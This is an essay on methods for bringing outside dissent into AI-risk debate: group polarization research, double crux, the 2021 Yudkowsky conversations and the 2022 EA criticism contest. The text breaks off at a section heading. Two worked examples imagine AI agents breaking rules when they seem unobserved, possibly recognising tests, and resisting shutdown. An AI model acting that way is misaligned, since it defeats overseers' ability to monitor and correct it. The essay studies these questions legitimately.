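# Red-teaming contests, double crux and adversarial collaboration as remedies for insular AI risk discussion

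## Why AI risk communities look for outside dissent, and how to tell whether it helps

Red-teaming contests, double crux and adversarial collaboration are methods for bringing disagreement into a discussion among people who mostly agree. Over the past decade, people who worry that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential) have tried all three. They have also paid reviewers, offered prizes for arguments that would change their minds, and bet against their critics. These efforts respond to a concern about insularity, a group's habit of drawing its arguments, evidence and critics mostly from its own members. An insular group can be right, but its confidence deserves less trust because few people with the opposite view have looked for its mistakes.

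### The people, the forums and the money

Much of the money and many of the people in AI risk work come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many adherents have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety. In a 2024 survey of the movement, about 70% of members leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

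Much of the argument about AI risk happens on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and AI. Staff at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, write on the site of their grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, that they want people to be able to coordinate "even in the presence of strong disagreement." But openness alone does not attract opponents to a forum. People who find the case for AI catastrophe silly usually move on, while some of those it convinces spend years improving it, so the worried side can end up with the better-developed literature whether or not its case is better.

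The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and credits its founding partnership with the donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of public information and best guesses, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, against $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. That is roughly 70% of all the 2025 money in the digest. Critics who want a grant will therefore often have to ask the foundation that funds the people they criticize. Another large funder, the Future Fund, was the grantmaking arm of the crypto exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

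Outside critics of EA make nearly opposite complaints. Trump administration officials attack it for exaggerating the danger, while Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. Most of the remedies, however, try to examine disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the spread among well-known experts: 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are guesses, and the paper takes them from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group. Forecasting studies of the dispute compare a concerned group, who put a high probability on AI catastrophe by 2100, with a skeptical group, who put a very low one.

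For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in the "tool" cluster knew less of the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that explaining the concepts more clearly should come first. That may be right, but the "tool" cluster would also know less if people who already find the worry plausible are the ones who read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about empirical machine learning, although there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship.

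### Group polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussing it together. It first appeared in an experiment about risk, described in *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein 1999). J. A. F. Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave twelve problems to male graduate students of industrial management. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students had to give the lowest probability of the company proving financially sound that would justify the move. They each answered alone, then discussed the problems as a group until they reached a unanimous answer, then answered again in private.

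Twelve of the thirteen groups ended up accepting more risk than their members had at the start. Among the private answers, 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious and 45% did not change. Other researchers later found problems that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, contrary to the early impression that groups generally favor risk. The direction of the shift depended on which way the members leaned beforehand, and the further they leaned, the more they moved.

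The same pattern appears in discussions of politics. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Neither experiment dealt with AI, but if the pattern extends to AI, a reading group whose members think AI catastrophe fairly likely would tend to end up thinking it more likely, and a group of skeptics would tend to end up thinking it less likely.

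Psychologists usually give two explanations. According to the persuasive-arguments theory, people's views shift because of the arguments they hear. Each member has thought of only some of the arguments for the group's view. Discussion pools these arguments, and because the members lean one way, most of the arguments do too. Someone who arrives with three reasons to worry may hear six more and only one reason not to.

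According to social comparison theory, group members want others to see them, and want to see themselves, as suitably bold, for example, or suitably serious about a danger. They cannot tell what that requires until the others reveal their positions. A person who finds out that everyone else is bolder then adjusts. Sunstein supports this account with a finding that merely learning other people's positions, without discussion, produces a shift about half as large as discussion does. He adds that this is not conclusive, because other people's opinions are also evidence. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a reply to critics who thought both processes were at work, argues that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for the shift.

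*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates that tested the theories against each other by dividing each group into two camps of similar size. If comparison drives the shift, each camp should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. If arguments drive it, the gap should shrink, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. The gap shrank a great deal, although there was also a much smaller polarization effect. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a discussion by mixing the people in it. But the gap shrank less on more popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments. The same may be true of people who have argued about AI risk for fifteen years.

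Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the problem is a lopsided pool of arguments, the group needs arguments it has not heard, and it hardly matters who wrote them. An essay contest or a balanced reading list could be enough. Sunstein notes that groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, where the organisers supply materials on each issue, do not systematically polarize. If the problem is social comparison, a new essay will achieve little as long as members lose standing by agreeing with it. Organisers would have to change who hears dissent or how much standing dissenters lose, for example by collecting anonymous estimates before anyone speaks, mixing the membership, or assigning someone to disagree.

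Bringing in opponents can also backfire. Sunstein reports that people shift less when unfriendly members push the argument, and that a rival "outgroup" tends to increase polarization. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) found support in two studies for the idea that part of the shift comes from people repeating their own attitudes. A debate in which both sides keep restating their positions might therefore entrench both sides.

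### What the devices are

Red teaming means assigning or paying people to find the faults in a plan, claim or organisation. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, forum users Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) argued for an effective altruism (EA) version on the grounds that good criticism was probably in short supply relative to its value. They hoped outside experts would provide some, and one commenter asked how they planned to encourage anyone outside EA to enter.

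A crux is a claim that would change your mind about the main question if you changed your mind about it. If someone fears catastrophe only because they expect AI systems to resist shutdown, that expectation is their crux. A double crux is a crux that both sides of a disagreement share. The term also refers to the conversation technique people use to look for one.

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views jointly design the questions or tests that should settle their disagreement. Some of these projects recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. That record is a reason to take them seriously on AI, though it does not cover events as distant as 2100.

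### Five effects to look for

A device of this kind could have any of five effects, and it could easily have one without the others.

1. Outsiders take part. People from beyond the community write, review, argue or forecast.
2. Someone corrects a specific claim or model, such as a number in a cost estimate or a step in an argument.
3. Stated beliefs move. Participants, judges or readers give a different probability from the one they gave before.
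4. Money or plans move. A funder starts, stops or resizes a programme, or a researcher changes projects.
5. The remaining disagreement becomes clearer. Both sides can say what they disagree about, and preferably what evidence would settle it, even if nobody's probability has changed.

Participation is easy to count but is weak evidence that outside dissent helps, since a contest could attract hundreds of outsiders whose essays nobody acts on. It is also unclear which outsiders a group needs. Sunstein concedes that the right mixture of views is hard to specify without first making some judgment about the question under discussion. Corrections are stronger evidence, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, but many will be minor.

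A change in spending deserves more weight than a change in stated belief because it commits money. But budgets also change for reasons unrelated to argument, and a funder's new programme may owe more to rising share prices than to criticism. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, relays a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has now listed, and suspects that major donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI.

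### Agreement, accuracy and the missing comparison

Two sides' probabilities can draw closer together without becoming more accurate, so agreement alone doesn't show progress. Suppose the true answer is 250, and two people guess 100 and 300. Their average, 200, is off by 50. If they talk and both settle on 200, their average individual error falls from 100 to 50, which looks like learning, but the average of their guesses is still off by 50. If the lower guesser had been more persuasive, both might have settled on 100 and been off by 150.

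In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues gave 144 participants simple estimation tasks and found that even mild social influence could undermine the accuracy that crowds often achieve. Estimates grew more alike, but the group's collective error did not improve. Participants also became more confident, which Lorenz and colleagues call the "confidence effect". Influence may not always hurt, however. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the results of an earlier experiment with a simple mathematical model, in which the outcome depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially.

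Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If a skeptic who gives it a 1% chance and a concerned forecaster who gives it 30% both move to 10%, one of them has probably moved in the wrong direction, and there is no way to tell which. Forecasters can score shorter-term questions in the meantime, but the results help only as far as they bear on the long-term question.

Even a simpler claim, that a method changed what people believe, needs a comparison. In Field's survey, participants rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that avoided existential risk. The *WIRED* readers' ratings could change simply because they read something and answered twice, so only the difference between their change and the other groups'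 counts as an effect of the warnings.

Contests and prizes generally lack such a baseline. Their entrants and judges are volunteers, there is no comparable EA movement that went without the contest, and news also changes people's views. In November 2022 alone, FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which, as Field notes, significantly changed how survey participants saw progress towards human-level AI. Suppose a community's average probability of catastrophe is 20% both before and after a contest. The contest may have had no effect, or it may have offset news that would otherwise have raised the average to 25%. If the average falls to 15% instead, the critics may have been persuasive, or the most worried members may have stopped answering surveys.

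Changes in plans are no easier to interpret. A funder who drops a programme after a critique may have intended to drop it anyway, and one who accepts a critic's point may never credit the critic. Without a comparison group, the most useful evidence is often a named person's account of which argument led them to change a particular number or plan, though people sometimes misjudge why they changed their minds.

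## Double crux: a technique for finding what a disagreement rests on

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching double crux by late 2015. Duncan Sabien (2017), then a CFAR instructor, gave the first formal public explanation in *Double crux*, which CFAR also put on its website. Sabien ends the essay by hoping that the technique will help people think about hard subjects, and gives existential risk as an example.

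Double crux requires only two people and a few hours, with no judges or prize money. But it does nothing to bring outsiders into the discussion. Both people have to want to find out whether they are wrong, so the technique suits colleagues better than strangers or rivals.

### The procedure

People who argue to win have a reason to hide what their beliefs depend on. Sabien's chapter *Double Crux*, in CFAR's handbook, describes someone hiding their real reason in a list of eleven so that their opponent wastes time on the other ten. In double crux, each person instead tells the other which reasons their belief depends on.

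Suppose one person believes a claim A and the other does not. They look for a second claim, B, which they also disagree about. The believer would give up A on learning that B was false, and the other person would accept A on learning that B was true. Sabien's example for A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The handbook gives five steps:

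1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence counts, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it specific. Define the terms, choose a test case, and where possible argue about an action instead of a belief. Whether someone should be more outgoing becomes whether they should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning.
3. Look for double cruxes. The two can list their own cruxes separately and compare lists, or search together by saying what would make them stop believing.
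4. Check the result by imagining B settled each way. Would each person really change their mind, or is there some hesitation they have not mentioned?
5. Repeat with B as the new disagreement, until they reach something that research or an experiment could settle.

Double crux succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. They can still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying. Of the five effects to look for, double crux aims first to clarify the remaining disagreement, and a change of belief is a bonus.

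Eli Tyre, who taught the technique more than anyone else at CFAR, later stopped endorsing the five steps as a script. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* gives a shorter version for two people and a facilitator. The facilitator restates one person's point until that person agrees the restatement is accurate, then asks whether the point is a crux for them. The facilitator then asks the other person whether they believe the point and, finally, whether it would change their mind. Tyre usually schedules at least four hours for a real conversation. Most of that time is spent dealing with defensiveness and putting what one person means into terms the other can use.

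### A disagreement about AI, worked through

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and Ben thinks the chance is about 1%. Ana says that AI is getting out of control, and Ben answers that AI is a tool. Neither claim is specific enough to check. But they work at the same company, which lets AI agents run unsupervised on its servers overnight, and Ana wants this to stop. So they set aside their forecasts and argue about whether the company should pay people to supervise the overnight runs.

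The facilitator asks Ana for her main reason. She thinks the agents may break rules when they appear to be unobserved. She would drop her demand if they didn't, so this is a crux for her. Ben doubts that the agents behave any differently at night, but he would pay for supervisors if they did. They now have a double crux, though it is still too vague to test because every agent makes some mistakes.

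They repeat the process and agree on a test with a numerical threshold. The company will give the agents 1,000 tasks in which monitoring appears to be off and 1,000 similar tasks in which it appears to be on. They agree that the company should hire supervisors if the agents break an explicit rule at least ten more times in the first set than in the second, and not otherwise. Ana expects about forty more breaches and Ben expects two or three. By Sabien's standard they have already succeeded, although nobody has run the test.

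In the fourth step, Ana could still imagine a difference of zero and find that it would not reassure her, because a capable agent might recognise the test. In that case, either they need a better test or her crux was something else.

Even a clear result would settle only the staffing question. Ana's 30% depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet, so she could lose the argument about the night shift and barely change her estimate. Each round that makes a claim easier to check can also make it less relevant to the original question, and much less relevant when that question is about catastrophe by 2100.

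### The theory behind it

As background, the handbook cites Aumann's agreement theorem, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. The theorem concerns two people with the same prior, meaning that they gave the same probability to everything before they saw any evidence. They then learn different things, and each updates perfectly by the rules of probability. If the probabilities they end up giving some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

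The proof starts with all the situations that are consistent with what is common knowledge. The first person's possible states of information divide these situations into groups. In every group that person would give the event probability *p*, since otherwise the number would not be common knowledge. The probability across all the situations is therefore also *p*. The same reasoning for the second person gives *q*. Both numbers are the same quantity calculated from the same prior, so they are equal.

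Real people meet none of these conditions exactly. The common prior is the hardest to meet for AI risk, because people start from different views of how new technologies usually turn out, and the theorem gives them no way to decide whose starting point is better. The theorem also doesn't involve cruxes, since two ideal reasoners can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities, without giving any reasons. It therefore supports the idea that a lasting disagreement has a cause worth finding, but not that the cause is a single claim both people regard as decisive. Sabien acknowledges this gap in the handbook, which presents CFAR's extension to everyday disagreements as tentative and says it "has yet to receive formal study."

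### The objection from many considerations

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, made the most detailed case against double crux in a long exchange with CFAR's instructors on LessWrong in 2017. He argued that on most difficult subjects a reasonable person's confidence comes from many considerations of moderate weight, so single cruxes are rare and shared ones are much rarer.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben both start at odds of 3 to 224 on catastrophe, or 1.3%. Each of five independent considerations doubles the odds for anyone who accepts it. Ana accepts all five and Ben accepts none.

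| Considerations accepted | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ben) | 3 to 224 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3 to 112 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 3 to 56 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 3 to 28 | 9.7% |
| 4 | 3 to 14 | 17.6% |
| 5 (Ana) | 3 to 7 | 30% |

If Ben fully refutes one of Ana's considerations, she falls to 17.6%, which is still more than thirteen times his figure. If Ana persuades Ben of one, he rises to 2.6%. Neither of them has a crux, even though they disagree about everything on the list. Even if one belief in five rested on a single crux, and this were independent between people, both sides would have a crux in only one dispute in 25, and the two cruxes would still have to be the same.

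A crux can also matter more to one side than to the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, another researcher, about the quality of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI if he lost, but saw no reason why Shulman should think much worse of it if Shulman lost.

Lewis then proposed a way to test whether a stated crux really is one. If someone would give up B whenever they gave up C, then B can be true only if C is, so B cannot be more probable than C. A person who gives catastrophe a 30% chance, and names as their crux a claim they think only 20% likely, has contradicted themselves. Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of stated cruxes would break this rule, even among people who were good at the technique, and offered CFAR 5-to-1 odds on it. Those people would have mistaken strong considerations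 for cruxes.

Lewis also thought people should worry when they do find a real crux. It means that an important belief depends on one uncertain claim when the evidence is probably more spread out, and two people who agree on their crux may both be giving it too much weight. He preferred a method he had seen good philosophers use. Each side offers its strongest considerations, and together they rank them by how much each would change someone's confidence. They then discuss them in that order, moving on when the next one looks more productive. Lewis added that reading a book would often be a better use of the time.

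### The replies

Tyre agreed with much of this, and said that people often make progress without finding a shared crux. But in Tyre's experience, disputes came down to one consideration more often than people expect, particularly when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. Tyre gave the example of someone who believes that a dropped object will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and whose reasons include textbooks, school experiments and the whole of physics. They would give up the belief at once if they found out they were standing on the moon, without doubting any of those reasons. Tyre suggested that many disagreements are like this, with one person assuming they are on Earth, the other assuming they are on the moon, and neither thinking to say so.

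Tyre later generalized this point in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. If two people's beliefs depend on fifty factors, it would be a strange coincidence for nearly all of them to point one way for one person and the opposite way for the other. The factors are probably correlated because some deeper belief generates them, and that belief is the crux. In the example above, if Ana and Ben had each accepted or rejected the five considerations by tossing a coin for each, they would have had a 1 in 32 chance of differing on all five.

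This reply is good but weaker than it seems. If organisers pick the most and least worried people from a large group, the two sides will differ on most considerations even if those considerations are unrelated. Where a deeper belief exists, it may be no easier to check than the original question. The split between "tool" and "agent" views of AI in Field's survey is one plausible candidate, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle it.

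Sabien answered that most people, most of the time, do not carefully weigh many pieces of evidence; they rely mainly on one consideration and add the others afterwards. He expected careful reasoners, such as regular LessWrong users, to get less from the technique than the average workshop participant. He would value double crux highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it at 10–25%. But another member of CFAR's staff wrote in the same discussion that a typical belief has many cruxes, and Lewis took this difference as a sign that the instructors did not agree on what a crux was.

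Several defenders said that the all-or-nothing definition was only shorthand. In the probabilistic version, a crux is a claim that would change someone's probability of the disputed outcome enough to affect what they do. The size of a crux for a given person is the difference between the probability they would give that outcome if the claim were true and the probability they would give it if the claim were false. Suppose Ana thinks it 50% likely that AI agents will seriously resist being shut down by 2030. She would put catastrophe at 50% if they did and 10% if they did not, which gives her overall estimate of 30%. Ben thinks such resistance is only 5% likely. He would put catastrophe at 11% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not, which gives an overall estimate of about 1%.

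The question is now a crux for both of them, although neither would switch sides. If the agents resist, Ana's estimate is 50% and Ben's is 11%. The gap between them grows from 29 to 39 percentage points, but the ratio of Ana's estimate to Ben's falls from about thirty to less than five. If the agents don't resist, the gap shrinks to under ten points. Forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts scored cruxes in a roughly similar way.

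Lewis accepted looking for considerations like this one, but he objected to calling it double crux, since "look for key considerations" means the same thing in words everyone already knows. He seems to be right about the logic, because little about the technique is distinctive once a crux comes in degrees. Sabien's remaining defence was that the technique works as training, which is an empirical question. He argued that telling people to be open-minded and specific doesn't make them so, but that having them look for cruxes does, almost as a side effect. Sabien (2018), in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, said much the same of all CFAR's techniques, calling them "sort of fake", like the separate kicks and punches that beginners practise.

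### What evidence there is

CFAR had workshop participants pair off, choose something they disagreed about and try the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help. Of 124 people who filled in a form afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. Respondents rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average; those who said they had found a double crux averaged 8.1, and the others 7.6.

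The 49% falls within the range that Sabien said would justify the effort, and it counts against the claim that shared cruxes almost never exist. But the participants chose their own topics, had just heard a class on cruxes and decided for themselves what counted as a crux. The half-point difference is small, and pairs who got on well may have been more likely both to enjoy the conversation and to report success.

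Tyre also ran half-day and full-day test sessions at weekends, and reported that people left the full-day ones much more skilled. Tyre based this on personal impression and a count of conversations that ended in agreement. Most of the complete resolutions Tyre could remember were between CFAR staff. In the later essay, Tyre doubts that most participants learn the skill from the 55- to 70-minute workshop class, and estimates that teaching one person takes about three hours. Tyre thinks the class's main benefit is that people leave with the word "crux". Tyre also attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific, which people can do without looking for cruxes.

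The closest thing to a controlled comparison took place at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien led the other half in a discussion of how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. Sabien acknowledged that nobody had told the discussion group to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions. The difference may therefore show the value of being specific. Sabien gave no figures and did not say how CFAR had divided the participants.

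Lewis thought that evidence of this kind should persuade nobody, including CFAR. He compared it with a chiropractor's insistence that the treatment visibly works. Complementary medicine has a great many satisfied patients, but its treatments do no better than placebo in proper trials. The people judging double crux had invented it and stood to gain money and reputation if it worked. Participants had often paid thousands of dollars and spent several enjoyable days with people like themselves. Lewis objected that CFAR taught people about exactly these biases but made no allowance for them in its own case, though he was not accusing anyone of lying. He offered 4-to-1 odds that if CFAR ever got a study through peer review, the study would show no significant benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance.

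Other readers complained that nobody could point to a public example. Sabien and his colleagues replied that nearly all their successes had happened in person, and offered to hold public conversations with anyone who doubted the method. When two LessWrong users published an attempt, Lewis saw good habits of discussion in it but no double crux. He had said the same of an earlier account by another writer. One critic argued that the technique solves a problem that almost never comes up, because some disagreements can be settled by checking Wikipedia and others depend on values that no fact will change. Dan, a CFAR staff member, thought the technique suited a narrower range of cases than the word "disagreement" suggests, and advised learners to start from a short list of suitable ones.

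No controlled trial of double crux with human participants seems to have appeared by December 2026. Nine years is a long time to go without one, since the technique needs only two people and a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to double crux, to Lewis's ranked considerations or to ordinary discussion with a request to be specific, then compare how well they predict questions with known answers. The lack of a trial is not evidence that the technique fails, but it leaves the case for double crux about where it was in 2017.

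### Versions that use AI

Developers have tried using a language model as the facilitator. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* (2024) introduced a program built on OpenAI's GPT that guided two people through a conversation on Slack or Discord. Its developers drew on Tyre's pattern and hoped to help people who had no trained facilitator. They recommended it for people building something together, such as colleagues choosing a venue for an event. They thought it less useful for personal values and for "deeply technical or highly abstract topics", which include much of the argument about AI risk. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and left the code open, without publishing any measurement of whether the bot had helped.

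The strongest experimental result comes from conversations between AI models, with no human participants. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted double crux for cases where a weaker judge has to rely on stronger AI models. Two models gave different answers to an expert-level question, and one answer was correct. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In the adapted double crux condition, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement in every round, updated their confidence and could switch to the other's answer. The judge chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after double crux, compared with 49.2% after a debate.

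The judge's accuracy depends mainly on how often the models converge on the truth and how often the judge picks the right side when they don't converge. In debate the models can't converge, because neither may concede. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore come from letting the models change their minds, with or without a crux. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They describe an "agreement trap", in which both models settle on the wrong answer, and people can fall into it too.

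In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), two rival camps of researchers used an AI tool to set out their claims and structure their dispute. Their confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results of joint experiments. The study did not compare the tool with other ways of resolving disputes, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed.

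### The 2021 conversations

In the autumn of 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, held long text conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and with Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. The conversations, which MIRI began publishing that November, are the best-known public attempt to find what a disagreement about AI risk rests on. The participants didn't follow the five steps of formal double crux, but they did much of what CFAR recommends. They restated each other's views, looked for the source of their differences and tried to find predictions on which they disagreed.

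All three already took the danger seriously, so the conversations included no skeptics. Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that a very capable AI pursuing the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous. They disagreed about whether an AI could do the most useful kinds of work, such as hard scientific research, without becoming such a system. Neither persuaded the other, and they found no test that both would accept.

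Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to surpass people eventually, and argued mostly about speed. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with AI visibly transforming the economy for some years before becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the decisive jump could come with little economic warning. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected much the same world for the next few years.

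One disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky did find was over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students with six very hard problems. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be able to do so by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have the ability by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Christiano recorded both forecasts and wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to about 50%.

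In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although he too had committed only to a probability well below 50%.

The result is weaker evidence about the larger dispute than the headline suggests. If we take the forecasts as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, the outcome was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, an outcome to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, the same person would have moved only to about 52–48 in Christiano's favour. The question was a crux for Christiano in the probabilistic sense, since he had said in advance how far it would move him. It was much less of a crux for Yudkowsky,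 because a failure to win gold would have been only slight evidence against him. The question also concerned only how fast AI would improve, and the result did not affect Yudkowsky's disagreement with Ngo.

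## The 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

An essay contest is less demanding for both sides than double crux, which needs an opponent willing to sit down for an afternoon. Critics write when and where they like, and the organisers pay for the work they find useful. The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, held in 2022, invited criticism of anything in effective altruism, from charity evaluation to population ethics. AI was one subject among many, but two entries addressed the central argument for worrying about it.

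### Rules, judges and money

The three forum users who had proposed the idea in March 2022 were Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum; Fin Moorhouse of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Joshua Teperowski Monrad of the grantmaker Effective Giving. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022), published on 1 June, set a deadline of 1 September. CEA provided organisational support. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, which let other people choose some of the fund's grants.

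The organisers set aside $100,000 for prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They offered another $100,000 for a single piece of work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement. Entrants needed no connection with EA and could stay anonymous or submit privately. Anyone who referred another person's winning essay would get 5% of the prize.

Judges were to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. A large change in confidence counted, even if the judge still believed the same thing. The rules also said judges would look for entries that were critical, important, constructive, transparent about their reasoning, aware of existing replies, novel and focused. An entry didn't need all seven qualities, and an entrant who checked a text's sources and found them sound could still win. Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned entrants against criticising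 the actions or motives of a specific person, especially without asking that person first.

The 13 judges included the chief of staff of Open Philanthropy, three CEA employees and one of CEA's board members. Most of the others worked at or with organisations in the movement, but one was an independent blogger. No judge had a veto, at least two judges had to read each entry, and those with a conflict of interest were to step aside. One judge later left and two more joined.

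The contest drew 341 entries. The organisers disqualified about 45, mostly because the authors had written them too early, and about 60 became finalists. The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or between two and three per entry, which is few for essays that were often long and technical. Two judges, Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, cast more than a quarter of the votes. Some of the $1,000 prizes were based on only two votes.

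In October 2022 the organisers awarded $120,000 to 31 entries. Nobody got the extra $100,000.

### Who won, and for what

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two essays on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does. Bates, a self-described relative outsider to EA, first asked on the forum whether GiveWell's models were the best thing to criticise. He then rebuilt its cost-effectiveness model from scratch and found only minor errors, but he objected that GiveWell calculated its results from single best guesses, without using health economists' standard tools for showing how uncertain such results are. The judges admired the work but doubted that it should change which charities GiveWell recommends.

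Two entries won $20,000 each. Jennifer Lin reviewed a well-known AI forecast, and Lukas Gloor proposed a way of thinking about population ethics that doesn't rely on an objective ranking of possible worlds.

The seven runners-up, which won $5,000 each, included Nuño Sempere's estimate that $200 million of Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants in global health. Two anonymous authors reviewed CEA and a charity evaluator for animal causes. Haydn Belfield wrote about Leo Szilárd, the physicist who pressed for an American atomic bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, the Cold War nuclear planner. Belfield feared that well-meaning people in AI would likewise convince themselves that they were in a race against a dangerous opponent. Apart from one private entry whose subject the organisers did not disclose, Lin's and Belfield's were the only winning entries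 mainly about AI. Together they won $25,000, about a fifth of the prize money.

One reader later went through the summaries of the 31 winners and counted only four that criticised effective altruism itself, meaning that they made criticisms a skeptical outsider might make or that might lead a member to consider leaving. The four were Michael Nielsen's notes on the movement, Tyler Alterman's account of a life devoted to it, Abraham Rowe's list of critiques he wanted someone to write, and an essay on disillusionment by a forum user named Helen. Together they won $12,000, a tenth of the total prize money.

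The count is fair on that definition, but the definition leaves out some quite radical work. David Thorstad won $1,000 for a paper on what someone must assume about the future to conclude both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Richard Pettigrew won the same amount for arguing that a risk-averse person should reject the usual reasoning about extinction. Neither paper attacks the movement, but if either is right, a good part of the movement's spending on the far future needs a new justification, a larger consequence than most general complaints about EA would have.

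The most vocal critics outside EA did not take part. One judge, who described their own views as leftist and non-consequentialist, said this was unsurprising because people who think EA should disappear have little reason to help improve it. The judge found critiques of EA as an existing social movement the weakest category of entries, and wanted better-informed ones from socialists and anarchists. The organisers did not publish how many entrants came from outside EA.

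### One judge's view of 170 entries

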